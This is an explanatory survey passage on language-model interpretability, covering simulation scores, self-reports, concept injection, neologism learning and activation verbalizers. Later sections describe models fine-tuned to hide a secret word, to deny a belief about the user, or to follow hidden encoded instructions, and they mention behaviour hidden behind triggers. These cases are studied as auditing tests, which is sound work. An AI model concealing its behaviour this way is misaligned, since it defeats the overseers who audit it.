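# How language models explain their learned concepts and relations to other agents, and how to test those explanations

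## What an explanation of a learned concept must get right

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. As the model processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers that represent its interpretation of that input. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call these numbers opaque to a human reader. They and several other research groups use a language model to turn the numbers into sentences.

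Explaining a learned concept involves three roles. The target model is the one under study. The explainer writes the explanation, and may be the target model itself, a copy of it or another model. The listener, a person or a model, uses the explanation for a task, such as predicting what the target model will do next. An explanation like "this part of the model responds to city names" is easy to communicate, but it can easily be wrong in ways that rereading it won't reveal.

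### The parts of a model that explanations refer to

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, an activation contains about 4,000 numbers.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the list it receives instead of overwriting it. This running total is called the residual stream. Later layers read from it, and the model finally uses it to predict the next token. Part of each layer is a block of simple units called neurons (the MLP, for multilayer perceptron). *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding one fixed vector to the residual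 stream, multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires. To understand a neuron, we therefore need to know both what makes it fire and what it adds to the stream.

A feature is a direction in a model's activation space that responds to a recognisable kind of input. The feature's activation is a single number that measures how far the model's activations point along that direction. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, give the example of a direction that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", for which the description "city names" would fit. Anthropic (2025) defines features more strictly, as interpretable building blocks that the model uses in its computations. Showing that the model uses a feature requires separate evidence.

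Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from the few entries active at that moment. Li and colleagues used dictionaries of about 131,000 features per layer. SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, but that premise is now in dispute. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in one open model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. The same tests of an explanation apply to neurons and SAE features, because both yield one number per token.

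Researchers can intervene on activations as well as observe them. In activation patching, they replace an activation with one from another run and observe the output. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the inputs "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". If copying an activation from the Rome run into the Paris run changes the answer from "France" to "Italy", that activation matters for the answer. In steering, researchers add a vector to activations to change the model's behaviour. If a direction represents cities, adding it to the activations might make the model mention cities unprompted.

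### Four things an explanation may be true of

Suppose a model reads "Tokyo is lovely. The local currency is the" and continues with "yen". An explainer describes the activation on "Tokyo" as "Japan". That description could be true in four different ways.

An explanation could be true of the input text. Anyone who has read the sentence can say that Tokyo is in Japan without looking inside the model. An explanation could also be true of the model's behaviour. The model answers "yen" here, and if it answers "won" when Seoul replaces Tokyo, its answers change with the country. Testing this only requires running the model on changed inputs.

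The word could also describe what the activation encodes, meaning that some procedure can recover the country from those numbers. Or it could describe what the model uses, meaning that the model relies on information about Japan at that point to get from "Tokyo" to "yen", and would answer differently if someone altered that information. Encoding is the weaker claim, because the activation on "Tokyo" may well encode the city's size too, and the choice of "yen" need not depend on it.

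*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) bases its tests on the difference between a concept being encoded in a model and being used by it. The paper argues that this difference matters in practice because someone who wants to edit a model has to know which neurons it uses to represent the concept. Changing neurons that only correlate with the concept won't change the model's behaviour.

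### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it is true of the computation that produced the model's behaviour. It is plausible if it convinces a reader or fits the input text, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out this distinction and warn that conflating the two is dangerous. They describe a text generator that learns from example explanations to justify another component's decisions. It will learn to sound like the examples, but nothing in its training ties its output to how the component made the decision. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, presumably because an implausible one would at least put the reader on guard.

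*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds utility, meaning whether an explanation helps its user reach a goal, such as deciding when to rely on the model. Utility does not imply faithfulness either. A user may decide better because the explanation mentions something in the text that the model did not use.

Researchers measure faithfulness only through proxies because, according to Sun, the decision process is not directly observable. Anyone with access to the model can in fact print every number in it, but nobody has a correct account in words to compare an explanation against. So researchers work out what should happen if the explanation is faithful, and check whether it does. For example, they delete the words that an explanation marks as important and see whether the model's confidence drops, or they insert a word that flips the answer and see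 whether the new explanation mentions it.

Each proxy has its own weakness. Deleting words can leave a text unlike anything the model normally reads. Sun reports that critics of the insertion test argue it measures only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether the same computation produced both the answer and the explanation. When Sun and colleagues trained models to improve on one measure of the faithfulness of written-out reasoning, the gains did not consistently carry over to other measures. Calling an explanation "faithful" is therefore not very informative without saying which test was used and how faithful the explanation was on it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) follows Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, and adds that the test must be capable of refuting the explanation.

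### The simulation score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023) introduced the best-known proxy for the quality of explanations of single neurons and features. It used GPT-4 to describe neurons in the much older and smaller GPT-2 XL. The explainer model receives passages on which a neuron fires strongly, with the activation beside each token, and writes a short description. A second model, the simulator, receives only the description and a passage, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token. A program then correlates the predicted activations with the real ones.

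The result is the simulation score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, write it as an ordinary Pearson correlation:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(p_i-\mu_p)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_p}$$

Here $a_i$ is the real activation on token $i$, $p_i$ is the predicted activation, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each series. A score of 1 means the two series rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

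In an invented example, a feature has activations of 8, 0, 0 and 6 on four tokens, and a simulator works from three candidate descriptions.

| | Tokyo | is | lovely | Paris | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 | |
| "City names" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.98 |
| "Asian capitals" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| "Capitalised words" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.98 |

The real activations average 3.5, so they deviate from their mean by 4.5, −3.5, −3.5 and 2.5. The predictions from "city names" average 5 and deviate by 5, −5, −5 and 5. Multiplying the two sets of deviations token by token and adding the products gives 70. The squared deviations add up to 51 for the real activations and 100 for the predictions, so the correlation is 70 / √(51 × 100) = 0.98. For "Asian capitals" it is 45 / √(51 × 75) = 0.73. Correlation ignores scale, so it does not matter that the simulator guessed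 10 where the truth was 8.

By this measure, most of the 2023 descriptions were poor. OpenAI released descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons. Huang and colleagues counted only about 1,700 that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI's team judged most of these not very interesting. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in one layer. Later researchers still took a similar approach to SAE features, according to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).

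The descriptions have also become much better. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents experiment on the neurons of a recent open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, before describing them. Using only the descriptions, a judge model could distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is a fairly easy comparison, though, and the simulation score has the same weakness.

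### What the score leaves open

"Capitalised words" scores the same as "city names" in the table because the two explanations make the same predictions for all four tokens. Adding "Monday", which is capitalised but isn't a city, would distinguish them. "Asian capitals" still scores 0.73 even though it misses Paris, which accounts for nearly half of the feature's activity. A simulation score depends on the passages used, so the choice of passages determines which mistakes it can reveal.

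Neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of text may contain no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored neurons on a mixture of top-activating and random passages, which Huang and colleagues describe as five of each. Huang and colleagues showed that this score can miss errors in a description. For example, if a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description is "year 2000 and 2001", half of the description is false, but the score drops only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is about half a percent.

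Such sampling penalizes overly broad descriptions too little. EleutherAI, an open research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't", where the description "stop" still scores well in simulation. Oikarinen and colleagues tested for this problem systematically. They took the correct labels for a unit, doubled the number of positive labels at random, and checked whether the score fell, as it should. Correlation fell for 99.9% of units with evenly sampled inputs, but for only 60% with the mixture of top and random inputs. Correlation also performed best of the measures they compared on neurons with known functions, so the formula is sound and the problem is the sampling.

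Huang and colleagues audited 300 descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, all with scores of at least 0.8. The neurons fired on 64% of the test phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the phrases that made them fire fitted the descriptions. The neuron described as "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not on "Thursday" in another sentence.

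This was a strict test, since any activation above zero counted as firing and the explainer had worked from the strongest activations. The evidence is mixed on whether weak activations deserve that much attention. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest range of activations accounts for very little of a neuron's causal effect. Tigges and colleagues found nearly the reverse, as silencing the weakest 92% of activations in their model raised its prediction error by just 2.9%. That result may not hold widely. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, compared 23 open models at the same rise in error and found that Gemma 3 models had to keep between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons on each token, compared with about 8% in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. A description of the strongest activations may therefore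 cover most of what matters in some models but less in others.

Better sampling would not fix the remaining problems, because the formula uses only real and predicted activations, not the model's output. If every later layer ignored the feature in the table, "city names" would still score 0.98.

OpenAI acknowledged this limit in 2023 with the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and "fires on full stops" describes it equally well in both cases. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a real case in a version of Llama-3.1-8B. One neuron makes the model more likely to output "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. But the machine-written description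 of what makes the neuron fire does not mention the name.

Bills and colleagues also scored explanations by replacing a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measuring how far the model's predictions moved. This took a lot of compute, and correlation seemed a reasonable substitute, so they mostly used correlation. That substitute looks weaker now that Huang and colleagues have intervened on neurons with high-scoring descriptions and found no evidence that those neurons carried the described concepts to the output. Newer descriptions do better on this count as well. Tigges and colleagues silenced neurons and then put simulated activations in their place, which undid 73% of the damage that could be undone, though this figure covers only strong activations.

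### Questions for a checker

A first test of an explanation is whether its content comes from the target model. If an explainer that saw only the sentence would also have written "Japan", then writing "Japan" is no evidence that an explainer read the activation. The explanation must contain privileged information, which the model's internal states reveal but the text and outputs do not. This is different from privileged access, the advantage a model may have in explaining its own internals. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes a simple check, which is to scramble the target model's parameters and generate the explanations again. If the explanations stay the same, the method was not explaining anything about the model.

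A listener should also be able to make correct predictions from the explanation. The simulation score is one way to test this, provided that the passages are new to the explainer and include near misses. Passages for testing "city names" should include "Monday" and "Japan" as well as "Osaka", and those for "Asian capitals" should include "Paris".

If the model uses the feature as described, then silencing it, patching it or steering with it should change the output in the way the description implies. The checker should write down the expected change before looking at the result, because otherwise almost any change can pass for confirmation.

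## Asking the model what it has learned

The simplest way to get an explanation is to ask the target model for one in ordinary language. The model then serves as its own explainer, and is given no activations beyond those it produces while processing the question. It is hard to tell whether the answer draws on anything inside the model, because the model was trained on many human accounts of decisions and can produce a convincing one about almost anything. Researchers usually address this by first giving the model something specific, such as a rule, preference or concept, so that they know what the correct answer would be.

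### Stating a rule

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduces ArticulateRules, a test built from rules that fit in one short sentence, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". Each input is a string of five words, which the rule labels True or False. The model sees a few dozen labelled strings and labels a new one. In a separate task, it sees labelled strings and has to state the rule. Many rules fit any small set of examples, so the test also includes altered strings, with a key word misspelled, translated or put in capitals. A stated rule counts as correct if it matches the model's own labels on both the original and the altered strings, even if it is not the rule the researchers intended.

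On the three rules that each model applied best, the 13-billion-parameter Curie stated the rule correctly 1% of the time, GPT-3 7% and GPT-4 72%. A model can apply a rule reliably and still be unable to put it into words. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) until it labelled over 90% of strings correctly for each of ten rules. It then stated none of the rules correctly in 200 attempts. Even after further training on correct explanations, it never stated seven of the ten rules correctly.

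Sherburn and colleagues did most of this work by June 2023, and current models would presumably score far higher. But the test's main limit would remain, which is that the labelled examples are in the prompt. Another model could read the same examples and state the same rule, so even GPT-4's 72% may reflect skill at describing patterns in text. The test also can't rule out hidden exceptions. A model might accept strings that contain either "lizard" or the made-up word "zyrpluk", and nobody would notice the second condition unless a test string met it.

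### Describing learned preferences

A stricter test questions the model without including the training examples in the prompt. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on behaviour such as risky or cautious choices, without any text that described the behaviour. According to Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, the models could then report these tendencies with significant accuracy, although nothing in the prompt hinted at them. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), however, describes this ability as unreliable in models that have not been trained on self-reports.

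Plunkett and colleagues wanted numbers instead of broad tendencies. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. "Macbeth", for example, always chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, including floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute has a random weight $w_i$ between −100 and +100, and Macbeth picks whichever option $o$ has the higher weighted sum:

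$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_{o\in\{a,b\}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,o_i$$

They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per decision-maker. The training data never included the attribute weights behind those choices. They then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights the models had learned. In fresh conversations that contained no choices, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute.

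The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The models couldn't have inferred the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. When the original models were asked the same questions, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. A correlation of 0.54 means that GPT-4o's reports account for about 29% of the variation in its weights, so they give some information about what drives its choices overall, but a single reported weight, such as the one for ceiling height, isn't reliable. Training on correct reports raised both models' correlations to about 0.75.

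It is less clear how the models do this. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models introspect, and they say the fine-tuning may have instilled accurate self-description as a side effect. There is some evidence for a simple mechanism of that sort. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites work in which a very small change to a single layer was enough to produce self-reports, and adding one steering vector had the full effect. If fine-tuning for risky choices amounts to adding a constant "risk" vector, the vector could push the model's choices and its self-descriptions in the same direction without the model examining its choices. The cited work also found that the effect weakens when a behaviour appears only after some trigger in the input. Asking the model is therefore less likely to uncover deliberately hidden behaviour, since a developer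 or attacker would probably put it behind a trigger.

### Reporting an injected concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used a method called concept injection to test whether a model can report something that exists only in its activations. To make a vector for "bread", he recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. On some trials he steered the model by adding the bread vector to its residual stream while it read the question and replied.

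A trial counted as a success if the model replied coherently, reported an injected thought before mentioning the injected word, and identified the thought correctly. The order matters because a model steered towards bread will soon write about bread, and could then infer the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most capable models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain the result. In one failed trial, the injected concept was "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. Even successful trials verify only that the model detected an injection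 and named the concept. Opus 4.1 also described how the thoughts felt, and Lindsey warns that such details may be confabulated.

In 2026 several groups repeated the experiment on open models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection in the few dozen trials without one. Qwen detected 54% of injections at its best layer but named no more than 14% correctly at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". If the model could even partly identify the injected concept, its wrong guesses should resemble the right answers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects something unusual but makes up what the concept is, and that its correct guesses occur because the injection itself makes the model more likely to say the word. *Mechanisms of Introspective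 Awareness* (2026) supports part of this conclusion. It traced detection and naming in Gemma 3 27B to largely separate mechanisms in different layers.

The low false-alarm rates also deserve some suspicion. They depend on training. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought on 42% of trials without an injection and on about the same share of trials with one. The rates also come only from trials with unmodified activations. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen other questions during injection, and at one setting it reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time. It said yes more often to the question about injected thoughts, so there is still an effect to explain, but part of it is probably a tendency to agree with odd claims during injection.

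A "no" isn't very informative either. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concept vectors into an earlier part of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, removed them, and then asked the model about the injection. It gave "yes" a probability of only 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document on how such introspection could work, this rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.8%. In Llama 3.3 70B, however, the same document cut accuracy from 75% to 38%. These rates shouldn't be assumed to hold for a newer model, because they depend so much on the prompt and on training.

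Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked what models are detecting when they correctly report an injection. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported injections in these trials too. When the researchers offered "manipulation through the text" as a third answer, the models still couldn't distinguish it from injection. A general sensitivity to anything unusual would explain both results.

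Detecting an injection may also be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) perturbed OLMo 3 32B's activations on one of nine sentences and asked the model which one it was. They also trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to answer from the model's activations. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time while the model was at chance (11.1%). By the end of training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Even in a network with random parameters, the probe reached 37.2%. An injection evidently leaves a trace that is easy to detect, so a model that reports it correctly need not have access to much else. Models hardly report some other states, even though those states can also be decoded from their activations. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected "pain"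 state changed a model's behaviour and could still be decoded at the point where the answer formed, but the model's reports of it exceeded those in matched controls in only one comparison, by 2.2 percentage points.

### Whether the model knows more than an observer

All of these experiments put something new into a model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked about something that models already have, namely their knowledge of which sentences are grammatical and which word is likely to come next. This is a convenient subject because the probabilities that a model assigns to text measure that knowledge directly. For two sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$ that differ in one grammatical detail, the model's direct preference is

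$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The stated preference, $\Delta\text{Meta}$, comes from asking the model which of two sentences is better English and comparing the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". If model A has privileged access to its own knowledge, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than model B's. The comparison is only fair if B is very similar to A, because any model will predict a similar model better than a dissimilar one. The 21 open models in the study therefore included versions of the same model that differed only in their random starting point.

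The models judged grammar well by both methods. But on the sentence pairs where models disagreed with one another, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, and it was no higher within a model than between very similar models. The word-prediction tests gave the same result, even on random word sequences, where there is no correct answer to make all the models agree.

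An earlier paper, *Looking Inward* (2024), reported that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. Song and colleagues object that the other models may have done worse only because they were too different. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) adds that training a model to predict itself changes the behaviour it has to predict. On one benchmark, the behaviour became more typical of models in general, so guesses based on other models also became more accurate.

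The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed, but the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest.

A correct report of an injected concept contains privileged information, because nobody could find the injection by reading the prompt. Singh and colleagues accept this. Song and colleagues looked for privileged access and did not find it, but a model can report privileged information without having privileged access. For example, Rubin and colleagues trained a probe that located the perturbation from outside the model better than the model did.

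Both sides can also accept that models often describe themselves accurately, since Plunkett and colleagues leave open how their models do it. Lindsey says that failures of introspection remain the norm, and Song and colleagues say that larger, closed models might do better than the ones they tested. The two sides still disagree about whether any model represents its own states as such, which Lindsey did not claim to show directly. Someone who only needs an explanation can leave that dispute open, treat the model's answer as a hypothesis, and ask a similar model the same question to see whether the answer required access to the first model's internals.

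### Giving the concept a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, ask a narrower question and check the answer by using it. Instead of asking a model about itself in general, they teach it one new word and ask what the word means. The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze every parameter of the model and add one new word to its vocabulary. The only thing left to train is the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input.
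2. Collect answers that show a concept, such as answers one sentence long, and pair them with questions that end "Give me a [new word] answer." Adjust the embedding until the model gives such answers.
3. Ask the model what the new word means.
4. Put that description in the prompt in place of the new word and measure whether the behaviour returns. Hewitt and colleagues call this plug-in evaluation.

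In its simplest form, the training looks for the embedding $e$ that makes the example answers $y$ most likely given the questions $x$:

$$\min_{e}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p(y\mid x;\,e)\big]$$

The version that worked better also uses the model's ordinary answers as examples of what to avoid. *Concept Tokens* (2026) describes a closely related method that trains the embedding on definitions of a concept instead of on answers that show it.

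Hewitt and colleagues tested seven concepts on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. For each concept, they measured how far a prompt moved the model from its normal behaviour towards the training examples, as a percentage of the gap between the two. For example, Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence training examples averaged 1.2. Asking for "a statement answer" brought the average down to 7.0, which closed 86% of the gap (35.9 of 41.7 sentences).

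| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The synonyms are single words that Gemma gave for the new word. For the long descriptions, Gemma answered twelve questions about the new word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into one instruction. This makes the 83% harder to interpret, because Gemma's answers can show the behaviour as well as describe it. If Gemma flatters the questioner while explaining the word, Gemini can identify the flattery from the tone of the answers, even if the explanation doesn't mention it.

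The long description works less well for "use-like", the concept of using the word "like" as often as possible. The new word raised the share of "like" from 0.3% of all words to about 9%, but the long description raised it only to about 3%. The description specifies a "solitary, introspective, and slightly awkward tone" and short, isolated thoughts, and mentions "like" only as one of several fillers. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini included even this mention because Gemma used the word so often.

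The solitary tone probably has a simpler source. For this concept, training started from the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for the trained word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Likewise, the embedding for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Training evidently changed the word's effect on Gemma's behavior more than it changed Gemma's descriptions of the word. An easy check would be to train the same concept from several different starting words and keep only what the descriptions have in common.

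High scores also need careful interpretation. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, more than the word it was supposed to explain. Its instructions are to reply with random words or strings of characters, cut answers short and misspell things. The training examples were supposed to be factually wrong or fatally flawed answers, which is a different behaviour, but both score well on the same scale. Plug-in evaluation shows that a description causes the measured behaviour, but not that it captures everything the word does or that the two work the same way inside the model.

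### The word "lack"

In an informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the single-sentence word. Gemma replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and gave its pronunciation as "ti-ak-o-i". None of this was true, because the word was a newly trained embedding with no spelling available to Gemma. The synonyms it then listed, including "no", "lack", "absence", "negation" and "void", fitted the invented etymology.

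The researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to a range of questions, although "lack" seemed to have little to do with single sentences. The average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to a single sentence. Asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers and finished with "Repeat." The researchers then tried the same phrase on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never seen the new word, and the median length fell from 37 sentences to 4.

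Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that seems unrelated to a human reader but has the same effect on models. It may not be entirely machine-only. The researchers relied on their own judgement that people would not read "lack" as "brief", and someone asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that it should be sparse. Both models also come from Google, so the transfer between them may reflect similar training more than anything all models share. It would help to know what random words do in the same slot. "Text", another of Gemma's suggestions in the main experiment, cut answers to 17.7 sentences, while "record" left them at 42.8.

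Even so, the case suggests that an explanation passed between models may help control a model without helping people understand it, although the two usually go together. Gemma's account of the word's origin was a confabulation, and a person who read the reply would have learned nothing about single-sentence answers. Yet a model given one synonym from that reply repeatedly behaved much as intended.

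This also affects how much to trust scores that use a model as the listener, including the simulation score. A description could score well because of associations that the explainer and the listener share but a human reader lacks. Using a listener from another developer would catch some of these cases. But if the explanation is meant for people, it has to be tested with people, for instance by having them use it to predict what the model will do on new inputs.

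## Training a second model to read activations

A model's answer to a question about itself may come from its internal states, from the prompt or from general knowledge. Researchers can try to narrow down the source by taking an activation from the target model, inserting it into a second model's prompt and asking the second model about it. The second model, called a verbalizer, is usually a copy of the target model, often with some extra training. If this worked reliably, an auditor could ask any question about any activation in plain English. But a verbalizer is also a language model with plenty of knowledge of its own, so it can answer correctly without reading much from the activation.

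### Putting an activation into a prompt

A transformer layer works the same way wherever its input came from. A researcher can therefore write a prompt containing a placeholder token, such as a question mark, and replace the placeholder's activation with one saved from the target model. The remaining layers then process the saved activation as if it belonged to the prompt.

Suppose a researcher saves the target model's activation on "Tokyo" and inserts it at the question mark in the verbalizer's prompt, "The country that ? belongs to is". The verbalizer continues with "Japan". This doesn't show that the target model had represented Japan at that point, because the activation may have encoded only "Tokyo" and the verbalizer may have supplied the country itself.

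Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, insert a single token's activation this way, without any training. They rely on the verbalizer and the target being the same model, so that their activations have the same format. If the models differ, researchers first have to learn a conversion between their formats. It is also hard to know in advance which layer to insert the activation into. Tests of Patchscopes usually try every layer and count a success if any output contains the correct answer, which is generous. In one set of tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Patchscopes averaged 0.38 with this scoring, but only about 0.1 with the source and insertion layers both fixed.

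### From no training to a million examples

*LatentQA*, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), trained the verbalizer to answer questions about a target model's activations. Pan and colleagues gave the target model instructions, for example to talk like a pirate, and saved its activations during a conversation. Another model, which was given the instructions, wrote questions about them, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", along with the answers. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of the target model to answer the questions from the activations. This verbalizer receives the activations of a whole stretch of text at once, instead of a single token's.

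Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, kept this design and made the training data larger and more varied. An Activation Oracle's prompt gives the layer that the activations came from, then one placeholder per activation, then a question. At each placeholder, the researchers add the target's activation $\mathbf{v}_i$ to the oracle's own activation $\mathbf{h}_i$ at an early layer:

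$$\mathbf{h}_i' = \mathbf{h}_i + \lVert\mathbf{h}_i\rVert\,\frac{\mathbf{v}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_i\rVert}$$

The fraction keeps the direction of $\mathbf{v}_i$ and discards its length, and the factor in front rescales it to the length of $\mathbf{h}_i$. Activations from any layer therefore reach the oracle at a size it can handle, but any information the target model encodes only in an activation's length is lost. Karvonen and colleagues add the vector because overwriting the placeholder at this layer made activations grow about 100,000-fold during training.

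The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

- 600,000 examples ask for the words just before or just after the point where the activations came from.
- 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive.
- 64,000 are questions about the target model's instructions, taken from LatentQA.

Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only about ten hours on one GPU. More varied training data generally helped, and using all three kinds gave the best results in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test.

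In all three kinds, the correct answer comes from text, so a person with the full transcript could answer every question without looking inside the model. Training therefore rewards an oracle equally for reading what the target model computed and for recovering the text that the target model read. Most of the dispute about these methods is over which of these a verbalizer learns to do.

### Secret words and fine-tuned behaviour

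Karvonen and colleagues mainly tested their oracles on models that had been fine-tuned to conceal information. The oracles had been trained only on activations from the original models, before that fine-tuning.

The hardest test used the game Taboo. Other researchers had fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each to give hints about one secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", without ever saying it. Karvonen and colleagues told each copy to reveal its word, then gave the copy's activations to the oracle and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

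In a second test, models acted on a belief about the user's gender but denied having one. The oracle identified the gender correctly about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a third, Llama 3.3 70B followed an instruction hidden in encoded text. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. On this test, though, clever prompting of the target model worked better than either. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, explains that the right prompts could draw out the instruction without access to the model's activations.

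The fourth test was whether the oracle could help identify what fine-tuning had done to a model. The researchers trained six models on a mixture of ordinary chat and bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. They ran each model and its original on a harmless request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and gave the oracle the difference. An AI agent read ten of the oracle's descriptions and, in some runs, also questioned the models before guessing what the fine-tuning had been about.

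The guesses averaged 2 out of 5, about the same as with an earlier specialised method and slightly better than with questioning alone. A 2 means the agent found roughly the right topic, such as medicine, but didn't notice that the advice was bad. Karvonen and colleagues argue that 2 was close to the highest achievable score, because only one of the six models misbehaved outside its topic. This defence is fair, but it also means the test can't show whether an oracle would recognise a harmful goal.

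### The same score without the activations

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) raises the main objection to this line of work. The paper tests Patchscopes and LatentQA, not Activation Oracles, but its argument applies to any verbalizer.

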